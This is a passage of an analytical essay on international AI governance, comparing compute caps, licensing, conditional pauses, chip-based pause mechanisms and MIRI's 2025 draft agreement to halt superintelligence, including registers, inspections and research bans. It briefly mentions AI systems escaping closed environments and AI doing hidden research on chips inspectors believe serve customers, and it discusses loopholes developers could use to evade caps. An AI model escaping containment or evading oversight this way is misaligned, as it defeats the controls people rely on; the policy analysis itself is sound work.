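Such a state would lose very little by joining, because it could hardly do the prohibited training alone, and it would gain the right to buy chips. In the formula, b is close to zero and nearly all the suppliers are members, so the state should join. A government that distrusted both the United States and China might still refuse. Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it.

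The margin for error is small, though. Ten thousand H100s provide about 1/4,400 of the world's AI computing power, and smugglers probably brought 66 times as many into China. Better methods also shorten the delay. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, then after three years the small state could match the original run in about 43 days on the chips it already had. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chips to become easier to get outside official channels as a violation requires fewer of them, but they think transfer controls would remain workable.

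Denial has much less effect on a large state with its own factories. If the United States and its allies signed a cap and China did not, China would already own more than four million H100-equivalents, going by its share of the world's compute since 2022. An export ban would not remove these chips, and a tenth of them could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days. Huawei would keep making more, and could sell some to small states outside the agreement that the parties had cut off.

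America's sevenfold lead in compute would be much less useful under an agreement that capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. In a race, the side with more chips can train larger models, but parties to the cap would have promised not to use their extra chips that way. To keep an outsider from overtaking them, they would have to hold its compute below the amount needed to train a dangerous system, which a sevenfold lead would not ensure.

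The ban would give China little reason to join either. China makes some of its own chips, so it loses less when others refuse to sell and v is lower. It also hopes to lead in AI, so it gives up more by accepting a cap and b is higher. If v were 4 and b were 5, the members would have to account for 112 percent of China's trade for the ban to give it enough reason to join. China would need some other reason, such as fear of the technology or a promise that the United States would stop as well.

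### When two rivals run the ban together

A ban run jointly by the United States and China would be stronger than the current US controls, because it would have the support of both the country with the most chips to sell and the country with the largest smuggling market. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China today, but under a joint agreement the Chinese government would have promised to stop it. Huawei could not legally supply the states that Nvidia was refusing. Malaysia and Singapore would face the same demand from both of their largest trading partners, whereas now the United States makes the demand and China opposes it.

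In return for this cooperation, the United States would have to give up its own controls. If parties normally approved chip sales to one another, Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they could afford, provided the chips went to monitored sites. Free trade in chips would give Washington less time to respond if China broke the agreement, since equal compute cuts the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model from 12 months to 4.4. If China withdrew, it would be outside the agreement with far more chips than current controls allow.

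The parties could limit that risk by letting Chinese companies rent monitored chips in third countries instead of importing them, since a state that withdrew would lose access at once. Beijing would have to accept that the United States, or a country under US influence, could cut off Chinese companies' compute, a kind of dependence it has been trying to reduce for years. Washington has required licences for such rentals since November, so it would have to start granting many of them for an arrangement it now treats as a loophole.

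## Four proposals for capping, licensing or pausing AI training

An agreement that denies chips to outsiders still needs a limit for its own members. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, of the campaign group ControlAI, drafted a permanent cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and a revised text followed in September 2025. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues, 2024) proposes licences. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which training continues until experts find the risk unacceptable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies on the chips themselves.

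| | Limit | Who monitors | Who judges | Consequences | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap treaty** | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Each state reports its own chips | The disputing states, by negotiation | None listed | No provision |
| **A Narrow Path** | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, ban above 10²⁷ | National regulators | A safety board in each regulator | Lost licence, deleted model, prosecution | No export controls |
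| **Conditional treaty** | Oversight above a compute threshold | Auditors | A network of AI safety institutes | Development pauses | The United States and China must both join |
| **Pause Button** | Threshold for a future body to set | Inspectors, registries and the chips | A body not yet chosen | Disabled chips, fines, sanctions | Export controls |

### A permanent cap

Miotti and Wasil propose a treaty whose members would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system, civilian or military, that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. The ban makes no exception for existing models, so members who applied it literally would have to withdraw GPT-4 and every frontier model since. Developers would also face regulation above 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in 12 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only on training runs above a threshold 100,000 times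 higher.

Compliance with a cap is easy to judge, because inspectors need to establish only how large a training run was, not whether it was dangerous. But members would make a large sacrifice from the first day and be tempted to cheat for as long as the treaty lasted, so they would need strong monitoring and penalties from the start.

The text contains neither. Members would report the amount and location of their large groups of chips. They would also agree that this reporting must make it possible to detect secret sites, but the text doesn't explain how. They would promise to negotiate in good faith about admitting independent evaluators and creating an agency to verify compliance. States in a dispute would settle it by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, so a state accused of cheating could refuse any method likely to go against it. Members would report suspected dangerous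 projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

Much like the Biological Weapons Convention, the cap treaty combines a firm ban with complaints to the Security Council. It would improve on the convention by having members protect whistleblowers, set up a hotline between leaders, and regularly test their plans for halting a training run.

The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it, so it could begin without the United States or China. A member could withdraw on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea cited a similar clause when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The notice period would give other members useful warning, but a state that ignored it would face no penalty and could keep buying chips from members after it left.

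Some of the wording would also make cheating easier. The 2023 text defines a FLOP as an operation on numbers stored with 32 binary digits, or bits. Developers now do most training arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a state could argue that few of the operations in a huge run counted.

Critics object that the draft treaty leaves enforcement to later talks. Miotti and Wasil present it as a template, and Wasil invited others to strengthen it. Leaving such details for later worked for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states signed in 1968 before negotiating their inspection agreements, but the IAEA had already existed for 11 years. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had no such agency, and their talks on inspections failed. The draft treaty sets no deadline for creating its agency.

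A ban also leaves open who may eventually build the forbidden systems. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combined a cap with a multinational consortium, and only the consortium could train above the cap. If members shared what it built, each would gain less by winning the race alone. Critics replied that if runs above the cap are dangerous, the consortium should not conduct them either, and if they are safe, states will want to conduct their own. The treaty does not include a consortium, though its future agency could lift the cap after finding compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

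### Licences

Miotti and colleagues wrote *A Narrow Path* to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would begin by passing their own laws and creating their own regulators. International institutions would follow in a second phase, to stop rivalry between states from destroying the limits. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a matching system with three licences:

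- Developers need a training licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Data centres and cloud companies need a compute licence if their chips perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, the speed of about 100 H100s. They must track their chips and check who their customers are.
- Companies that build products on a licensed model need an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically unless they make the model significantly more capable.

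Regulators would also forbid abilities such as improving other AI systems or escaping from a closed environment, however little compute went into the system.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* also proposes absolute limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run and 10¹⁹ FLOP a second for processing speed. The speed limit makes the training limit easier to enforce, because a cluster at that speed would need just over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. It would also be very disruptive, since Huawei's site at Horinger, which is small by American standards, already has eight times the permitted speed.

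A developer that needs a licence to keep working has something to lose, because a regulator could revoke the licence, delete the AI system and seek criminal charges. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil wanted companies to provide positive evidence that their systems were safe, so an unresolved doubt would stop the project.

However, each licence would come from the developer's own government. A regulator can stop two companies in its country from racing each other, but a government that fears losing to a foreign rival can approve every application. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) recommended an American regulator outside the Commerce Department, run by commissioners with staggered terms. That structure might protect the regulator from companies and from a single president, but probably not from a Congress and White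 House that both wanted to beat a foreign rival.

China has few regulators with that much independence. During its clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. China's civil nuclear industry has a better record, even though its regulators answer to Party-led ministries. It is also inspected by the IAEA. A licensing agreement with China might therefore depend more on outside inspection than on the regulator's formal independence.

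The order of the phases is also a problem. Countries would regulate themselves first and deal with cheating by states later, when China may be making more of its own chips and would lose less by leaving. But this order lets national regulators start work without waiting for a treaty.

### A pause triggered by a finding

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a treaty under which developers could train above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could halt development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

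Members would give up very little before any such finding, so they could sign without deciding whether they would ever stop. A finding would then require them to give up a great deal, because a model capable enough to alarm the auditors might also be the most valuable in the world. The government whose company built it would have the strongest reason to dispute the finding. Williams and Freund described a similar incentive within Anthropic.

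A finding could also make cooperation easier. If the institutes convinced both governments that a breakout carried more than a 34 percent risk of catastrophe, the tipping point with Gan's payoffs, each government would need little more than reassurance that the other would cooperate. But the American and Chinese institutes would each have to convince the other country's government.

Tests of AI models are not yet good enough for this. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and that the UK's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that failing a test for a dangerous ability probably means a model is safe in that respect, but passing does not necessarily mean it is dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a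 weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a bioweapon, though a trial by Anthropic did leave doubt.

There is also no agreed level of unacceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor design meets that goal, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for an AI system.

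The rule for combining the institutes' judgements would also affect which models are stopped. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each recognize a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly condemn a safe one 10 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If a pause requires both votes, they stop 64 percent of dangerous models and 1 percent of safe ones. If one vote is enough, they stop 96 percent of dangerous models but also 19 percent of safe ones. These figures assume honest voting, but a government could protect its own company if both votes were required, or halt its rival's if one were enough.

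Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Independent scientists on the panel might break a tie between two institutes, but neither government is likely to let them overrule it on a model it considers vital to its security.

Because the judges are so likely to deadlock, it matters what each proposal does when they can't agree. A cap stays in force, and a developer without a licence can't start training. Under the conditional treaty, training continues, which favours whichever state is ahead. Negotiators could reverse that default, as they did with the Iran deal's snapback, so that training stopped unless the institutes approved each further stage, which would make the treaty work much like a licence.

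### A pause built into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using offline licensing, in which a chip can perform a fixed number of FLOP before its owner needs a new licence from an authority. This works even for chips with no internet connection. If the authority stopped issuing licences, the chips would shut down or slow severely as they reached their limits, without any vote on sanctions.

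Manufacturers could add a simple version to existing chips through a software update, perhaps within a year. An owner who meant to cheat could refuse the update, and a capable government might disable it or forge licences.

Budgets for individual chips cannot identify a forbidden run either. A thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP using 10²¹ FLOP each, no more than each chip could use in 12 days of ordinary work. A stronger version would seal each chip in a box with a supervising processor, as in the design that Aarne and Petrie analysed. The processor would attach a receipt to the chip's results, recording how much compute had gone into them. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this to take several years of research.

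They also consider limits on how many chips can work together, which could be ready in less than a year. They concede that these limits are losing their value, because Google DeepMind researchers have trained models over connections with about a hundredth of the usual capacity.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not choose a single body to issue the licences. They suggest a national regulator or treaty organization for licences, a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN for export controls, and an alliance of chip producers for production quotas. The producers they name are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China would have good reason to refuse if those governments could decide when its data centres ran.

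In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an online critic argues that any world body strong enough to enforce a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let everyone examine the hardware's design, and they suggest that releasing a finished model might require joint approval from several parties. Requiring joint approval for chip licences would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but any of the approving governments could then shut down the others' chips by withholding consent.

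The Pause Button lists the most penalties of the four proposals, including fines, lost production licences, sanctions and the denial of chipmaking tools. Most of them would fall on companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the $1.3 billion penalty that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. That case shows a government will punish a company under its own laws, but it is poor evidence that governments would punish a powerful rival. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear and chemical inspectors have struggled with powerful states.

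The proposal is a framework rather than a treaty text, and it has no rules for leaving. A state that left would still need new licences for its chips, so the controls on those chips could serve as a penalty for leaving, unless the state's engineers could remove them.

### Watching declared sites and finding hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals, including *A Narrow Path* and the Pause Button, and sorted the measures by the three sub-problems of enforcement. They excluded proposals that mainly concern institutions, and their tables include neither the cap treaty nor the conditional treaty.

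| Purpose | *A Narrow Path* | Pause Button |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop forbidden work at monitored sites** | Inspectors, remote shutdown, approval before training, customer checks, licences for developers | Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, short-notice inspections, limits on connections between chips, offline licensing, customer checks |
| **Control new chips** | Register of chip locations, reports on compute use | Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, production caps, production tracking |
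| **Find hidden chips** | Satellites, aircraft, monitoring of power use | None |

Koopmanschap wrote the Pause Button paper with Al Ramiah and others, but the paper's column in the comparison is incomplete. It omits the paper's proposals for receipts from the chips, automatic shutdown, a register of where each chip is, and inspections of chip factories, as well as its brief mentions of satellites and energy monitoring. The column also lists a strict ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the paper gives that figure as an example of a ceiling above which regulators would look more closely.

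Across the eight proposals, the tables contain 56 entries for watching declared sites, 34 for controlling new chips and 30 for finding hidden sites. Declared sites have more entries than hidden ones partly because Koopmanschap and Barten list 15 kinds of measure for declared sites and only eight for hidden ones. The proposals include 47 percent of the possible entries in both categories. But two proposals, including the Pause Button, have no entry for hidden sites, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first. All three methods listed for *A Narrow Path* for finding hidden sites work badly on small ones. The cap treaty's protection for whistleblowers might help more there.

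*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, raises a related objection. It argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules of an AI agreement but not for enforcing them, because AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread throughout the economy. Al Ramiah and colleagues reply in effect that inspectors need to control only one of these, and that compute depends on a few suppliers. This is a good answer for new chips and declared sites, but a weak one for chips already hidden.

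### Compute as a proxy for danger

All four proposals use compute to decide which training runs to restrict or examine. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, arguing that more training compute goes with better performance, apart from "occasional surprising leaps". Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of a model's abilities miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

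Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a law. Some researchers would therefore add other criteria, such as model size, training data quality or expected abilities. Most of these are harder to measure or check than compute. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected abilities beyond GPT-4's in its proposed threshold, but admits that abilities are hard to predict and that the rule might be hard to enforce.

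DeepSeek-R1 is the usual counterexample, and *Beyond the Threshold* uses it to argue that clever algorithms can replace much of the compute. At an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, R1 would have broken the cap treaty but not needed a training licence under *A Narrow Path*. Developers could also train several models below a threshold and merge them, or use more compute when a model answers questions, which can greatly improve its performance. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count that compute.

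The usual answer is to revise the threshold. Members of the cap treaty would meet at least once a year to do this, but Heim and Koessler, two researchers who favour compute thresholds, think regulators should do it every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a cap revised annually is three times too loose just before each revision, while one revised every two months is only about 20 percent too loose. If it falls tenfold a year, the cap revised every two months is nearly 50 percent too loose.

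Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute, and would leave a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A regulator can do this fairly easily within one country. Between rival states, every revision would reopen negotiations, since a lower cap might stop one side's next model but not the other's.

Revising a compute threshold can't keep it useful forever, because the training runs it must catch eventually become too small to find. *A Narrow Path* is meant to last 20 years, so it cannot depend on compute limits alone. It would also have to rely on its ban on AI that improves AI, which is harder to verify.

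The harm a bad proxy does depends partly on what happens to a run that crosses the threshold. A developer with a harmless model above the line would have to accept an audit under the conditional treaty but abandon the model under the cap treaty. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* agreed that thresholds for different purposes should use different measures. Scholefield and colleagues in effect do this, using compute to choose which models to audit and the audits to decide whether to pause. But their auditors would have to rely on the same weak tests that lead others to prefer a limit on compute.

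## The 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence: limits, registers and inspections

MIRI's technical governance team tried to settle many of the details that those four proposals leave to later talks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published on 18 November 2025, has fifteen articles and notes on the reasons and precedents for them. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states to halt work towards superintelligence. The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would collect reports, count chips and propose changes to the rules. The council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years.

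An earlier version accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They call it a starting point in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, and admit that they are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. This could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign, and they sketch a gradual path that starts with a joint declaration and confidential disclosures.

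The 2025 draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that ability in advance, so any unauthorized training beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Biological Weapons Convention is weaker on this point, because a laboratory accused of breaking it can claim a peaceful purpose.

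### What developers could still train

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No report or approval |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Advance report, approved methods only, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Ban |
| **Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement** | Ban |

A developer planning a run in the middle range would give the technical body all its training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission or demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. The Director-General could exempt safe work, such as safety tests, self-driving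 vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

The draft agreement's counting rule avoids a weakness in the cap treaty, which defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. The agreement counts an operation on 8-bit numbers in full, so a developer can't reduce the total by using lower-precision arithmetic. But Scher and colleagues do not say whether successive runs on one model add up. If they don't, a developer could do twenty runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost twice the limit on further training, without having to report any of them.

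The agreement limits further training of existing models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many. Nobody can recall those weights, but governments can try to stop people from improving the models much. The main ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, is also below what some developers already use. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its members scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit so low. The comparison is imperfect because published models, unlike scrapped warships, remain in use.

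MIRI explained in a separate post that it chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. It admits it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts, and that 10²² FLOP would not be enough with any methods that researchers discover illegally afterwards.

One commenter on the post objected that regulators would find the cap extreme. It is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. The commenter suspected that politics had determined some of these numbers, and a member of the MIRI team agreed, adding that the post concentrated on safety. That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but it does not help a government that has to win support for the cap. The European and Californian laws only require precautions and disclosure above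 their thresholds, whereas this agreement would forbid training above the cap.

Another commenter raised the opposite objection, that nobody could enforce a limit if 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, since a single H100 can do that much computation in about 28 hours. The commenter thought governments should plan on the assumption that they won't have to enforce such a limit. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP is a hundredth of the size of the largest run the draft would leave unmonitored. Nobody has shown that training a superintelligence with so little computation is possible, but if it were, the draft's rules on chips would be useless and the agreement would depend entirely on its ban on research.

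The rules for the middle range would considerably burden ordinary developers. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars, which implies roughly $10,000 for a run of 10²². Any developer spending more than about $10,000 on one run would have to wait for inspectors from two foreign or rival governments. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may cover harmless programs such as spellcheckers. The exemptions could spare most harmless work, but the technical body would have to write them quickly, because developers would face the wait as soon as the agreement began.

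Either an American or a Chinese inspector could also stop a French company's 10²³-FLOP training run, and France would have no vote unless the two founders admitted it to the council.

### Registering and moving the chips

Inspectors cannot enforce limits on training unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a site declared to the technical body. A cluster of 16, the largest that could go undeclared, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Few individuals own that much hardware, but according to MIRI's *Summary*, a well-funded university laboratory has about that much.

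Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras added, but universities and small companies would probably have to move their machines to a larger site and use them remotely, like cloud customers. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too great a burden. They want few sites because inspectors would have to watch each one continuously. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, whereas the world may have 10,000 to 30,000 data centres big enough to hold 100 H100s.

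The draft agreement first defined a cluster by computing speed alone. An evader could have trained one model over the internet on thousands of chips, split into small groups that each fell below the threshold. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Its simulations suggested that this would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many sites.

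Members would also have to follow these rules:

- They would send the technical body a register of every cluster, with its location, the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. They would update it at least every 90 days.
- They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own country, and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. This makes it harder to hide chips in transit or shuffle them between sites ahead of an inspection.
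- They would treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report chips as broken, repair them and use them in secret.

The 120-day deadline conflicts with the plan's own timetable. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding all the clusters of 16 to 100 would take until the second year. Owners are supposed to report these smaller clusters by day 100, but some would not, so an honest government could submit an incomplete register that looked the same as a dishonest one's. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

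The timetable is more convincing for the chips that matter most, because the great majority of them are in relatively few large sites, which governments can find through sales records, power use and satellite images. But inspectors could start work on the agreement's first day only if governments had already located the sites and trained staff.

Inspectors would also track new chips through the production of memory and processors, packaging, testing and assembly, and follow each one until its owner installed it at a declared site. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. This tracking relies on the same narrow supply chain that makes it possible to deny chips to outsiders.

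The Executive Council could also limit the number of AI chips that factories make each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Without a limit, a state could build up a large stock of chips, then withdraw and start a dangerous training run within days. Growth in compute also shortens the response window in Gan's model, so a limit on production would address the main reason the agreement in that model fails. But the council can act only by consensus, so either government could block the limit.

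Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the existing chips and factories. A state that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild them, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because tracking the chips would probably be enough, and people would lose too much useful AI if the chips were dismantled.

### Checking what the chips do

Owners could keep using their chips to run existing models, which is called inference, so inspectors would have to tell inference from training. They could visit sites, use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the work that operators declare, much as Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggested, because training needs much faster connections than inference.

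If the technical body could not get enough assurance from these checks, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. An operator that obstructed the inspectors would therefore lose money. Under a weaker rule, it could keep working while the two governments argued about whether the evidence was good enough.

Governments already keep inspectors inside private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors on site. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities around the world. Chips that could report reliably on their own use would reduce the need for inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect such chips to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, owners would need inspectors on site or would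 have to leave their chips idle, which could be expensive even for those who did nothing wrong.

This part of the plan also assumes that inference is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is out of date. By July 2026 the laboratory staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for ways to pace AI development done largely by AI systems. Inspectors might now have to check what a model was working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require far more invasive checks, and that delay could make verification impossible.

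### Secrets and military sites

Armies and intelligence agencies own clusters larger than 16 H100s and do not want foreign inspectors near them. Members could therefore get separate arrangements for sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less foreign access. Scher and colleagues worry that other members might think this unfair. A more serious problem is that a government planning a secret training run would have good reason to put it at one of these sites.

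The register would list the location of every sizeable cluster in a country, which would create the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections help a rival to attack. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places partly so that governments could disable them more easily if a member broke the rules. A government that feared an unprovoked attack would worry that the register and the concentration of chips would make that attack easier too.

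Coe and Vaynman suggested a trusted third party that would report only whether a state was complying. The technical body could not do this, because it would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of a training site, and staff would review sensitive data under supervision. Another article bars members from seeing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But the technical body can obtain copies of models during training, and the draft does not explain how this rule fits with the body's duty to withhold nothing from the two governments. A company with valuable models would want that resolved before it admitted inspectors.

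### Why the draft also bans research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they propose it reluctantly. They give three reasons why a cap on compute would fail without research restrictions. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by about threefold a year on the estimate they use. Progress can also jump, as it did with the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. And researchers might find a different approach to AI that needs few specialized chips.

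The compute needed to match an existing model may fall much faster than the draft assumes. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher expects it to fall about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 200-fold. At the older estimate of a threefold yearly decline, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train at the start of the agreement with 10²² FLOP after about four years, and would not have to report the training. At a twentyfold decline, this would take about 18 months. If the faster estimate is right, the draft depends far more on its research ban.

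Members would have to restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training over many sites or to evade the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs, which would make a secret data centre smaller and harder to find.

The technical body would sort such research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Members would also have to stop the funding, teaching and publication of prohibited work. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. This boundary would be hard to draw, because a method invented to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

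Each government would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers, tell them what the rules forbid and punish offenders. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in organizations that formerly did AI research. The list of approved methods would also help officials detect forbidden research, because an unfamiliar technique in a monitored run would be a sign of it. Nobody would inspect runs below 10²² FLOP, so this check wouldn't cover them.

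Whether interviews are practical depends on who needs watching. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would mean 20 interviews each working day. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would mean 280 a day. Hardware companies employ about a million more people, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the companies rather than their staff. They admit that a few people working on an unconventional approach with ordinary computers would be hard to find. Interviews would also miss research done by AI systems on chips that inspectors think are being used to serve customers.

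The best precedent for a ban on publishing and teaching much of machine learning is American nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, information about atomic weapons has been secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. In 1979 officials tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on machine learning research would affect far more people and would almost certainly force American courts to decide.

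Some AI safety researchers object that the ban would slow alignment research, which benefits from capable models and large experiments. Scher and colleagues reply that relying on stronger AI to solve alignment would be an irresponsible gamble, since that AI might itself be uncontrollable. Developers could seek exemptions for safety tests, but a safety method that also improved general abilities might still be illegal. The objection is strongest if the halt is short, because the years lost to alignment research would then matter most.

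Others fear that enforcement would require a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says this was one of the most common objections to Plan A, which would also track chips. The worry applies more strongly to MIRI's draft, under which officials would track individual researchers and their jobs. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers. They argue that narrow legal powers and public oversight could limit the abuse, and that a race would be worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

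### Rules that can change for thirty days

The technical body can propose changes to the thresholds, the size of a cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can put such a change into effect at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The emergency power would be useful if someone published a way to train models with much less compute, because ordinary negotiations might take months. But the draft does not limit the power to tightening the rules. If the cap were raised for 30 days, a site with 100,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, and restoring the old cap afterwards would not undo it. A Director-General would struggle to justify raising the cap as a response to a security risk, but adding one sentence to the draft could rule it out.

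The draft also gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions, without making clear whether they can use it during the 30 days. If they can, the emergency power is much weaker than it looks. If they can't, a single official could halt research or training in both countries for a month, and removing that official would require both governments to agree.

When a tighter limit lapses, the looser one returns. A government whose companies stood to benefit from the cheaper method could therefore restore the old limit by doing nothing, even if the other government thought the danger was obvious. Under the snapback in the Iran deal, by contrast, sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The drafters could copy this by keeping an emergency limit in force until both governments agreed to remove it. Each government would then have to accept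 that a Director-General it could not dismiss on its own might restrict its companies indefinitely.

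## The 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence: judging and punishing violations

Suppose American satellites find that a warehouse in a member state has far more cooling equipment than its business needs, and the warehouse is not on the country's register of chip clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out what should happen next. Scher and colleagues modelled most of the steps on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, with shorter deadlines.

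The United States would notify the country concerned, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because digital developments spread quickly, and they suspect even five days may be too long. If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, it could ask the council for help. The council could share what it knew, ask the technical body to gather documents, hold closed meetings with experts, or order a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site that one party suspects.

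| Step | Deadline | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| **The suspect acknowledges the concern** | 36 hours | Nobody |
| **The suspect explains** | 5 days | Nobody |
| **The council orders an inspection** | None | Every council member |
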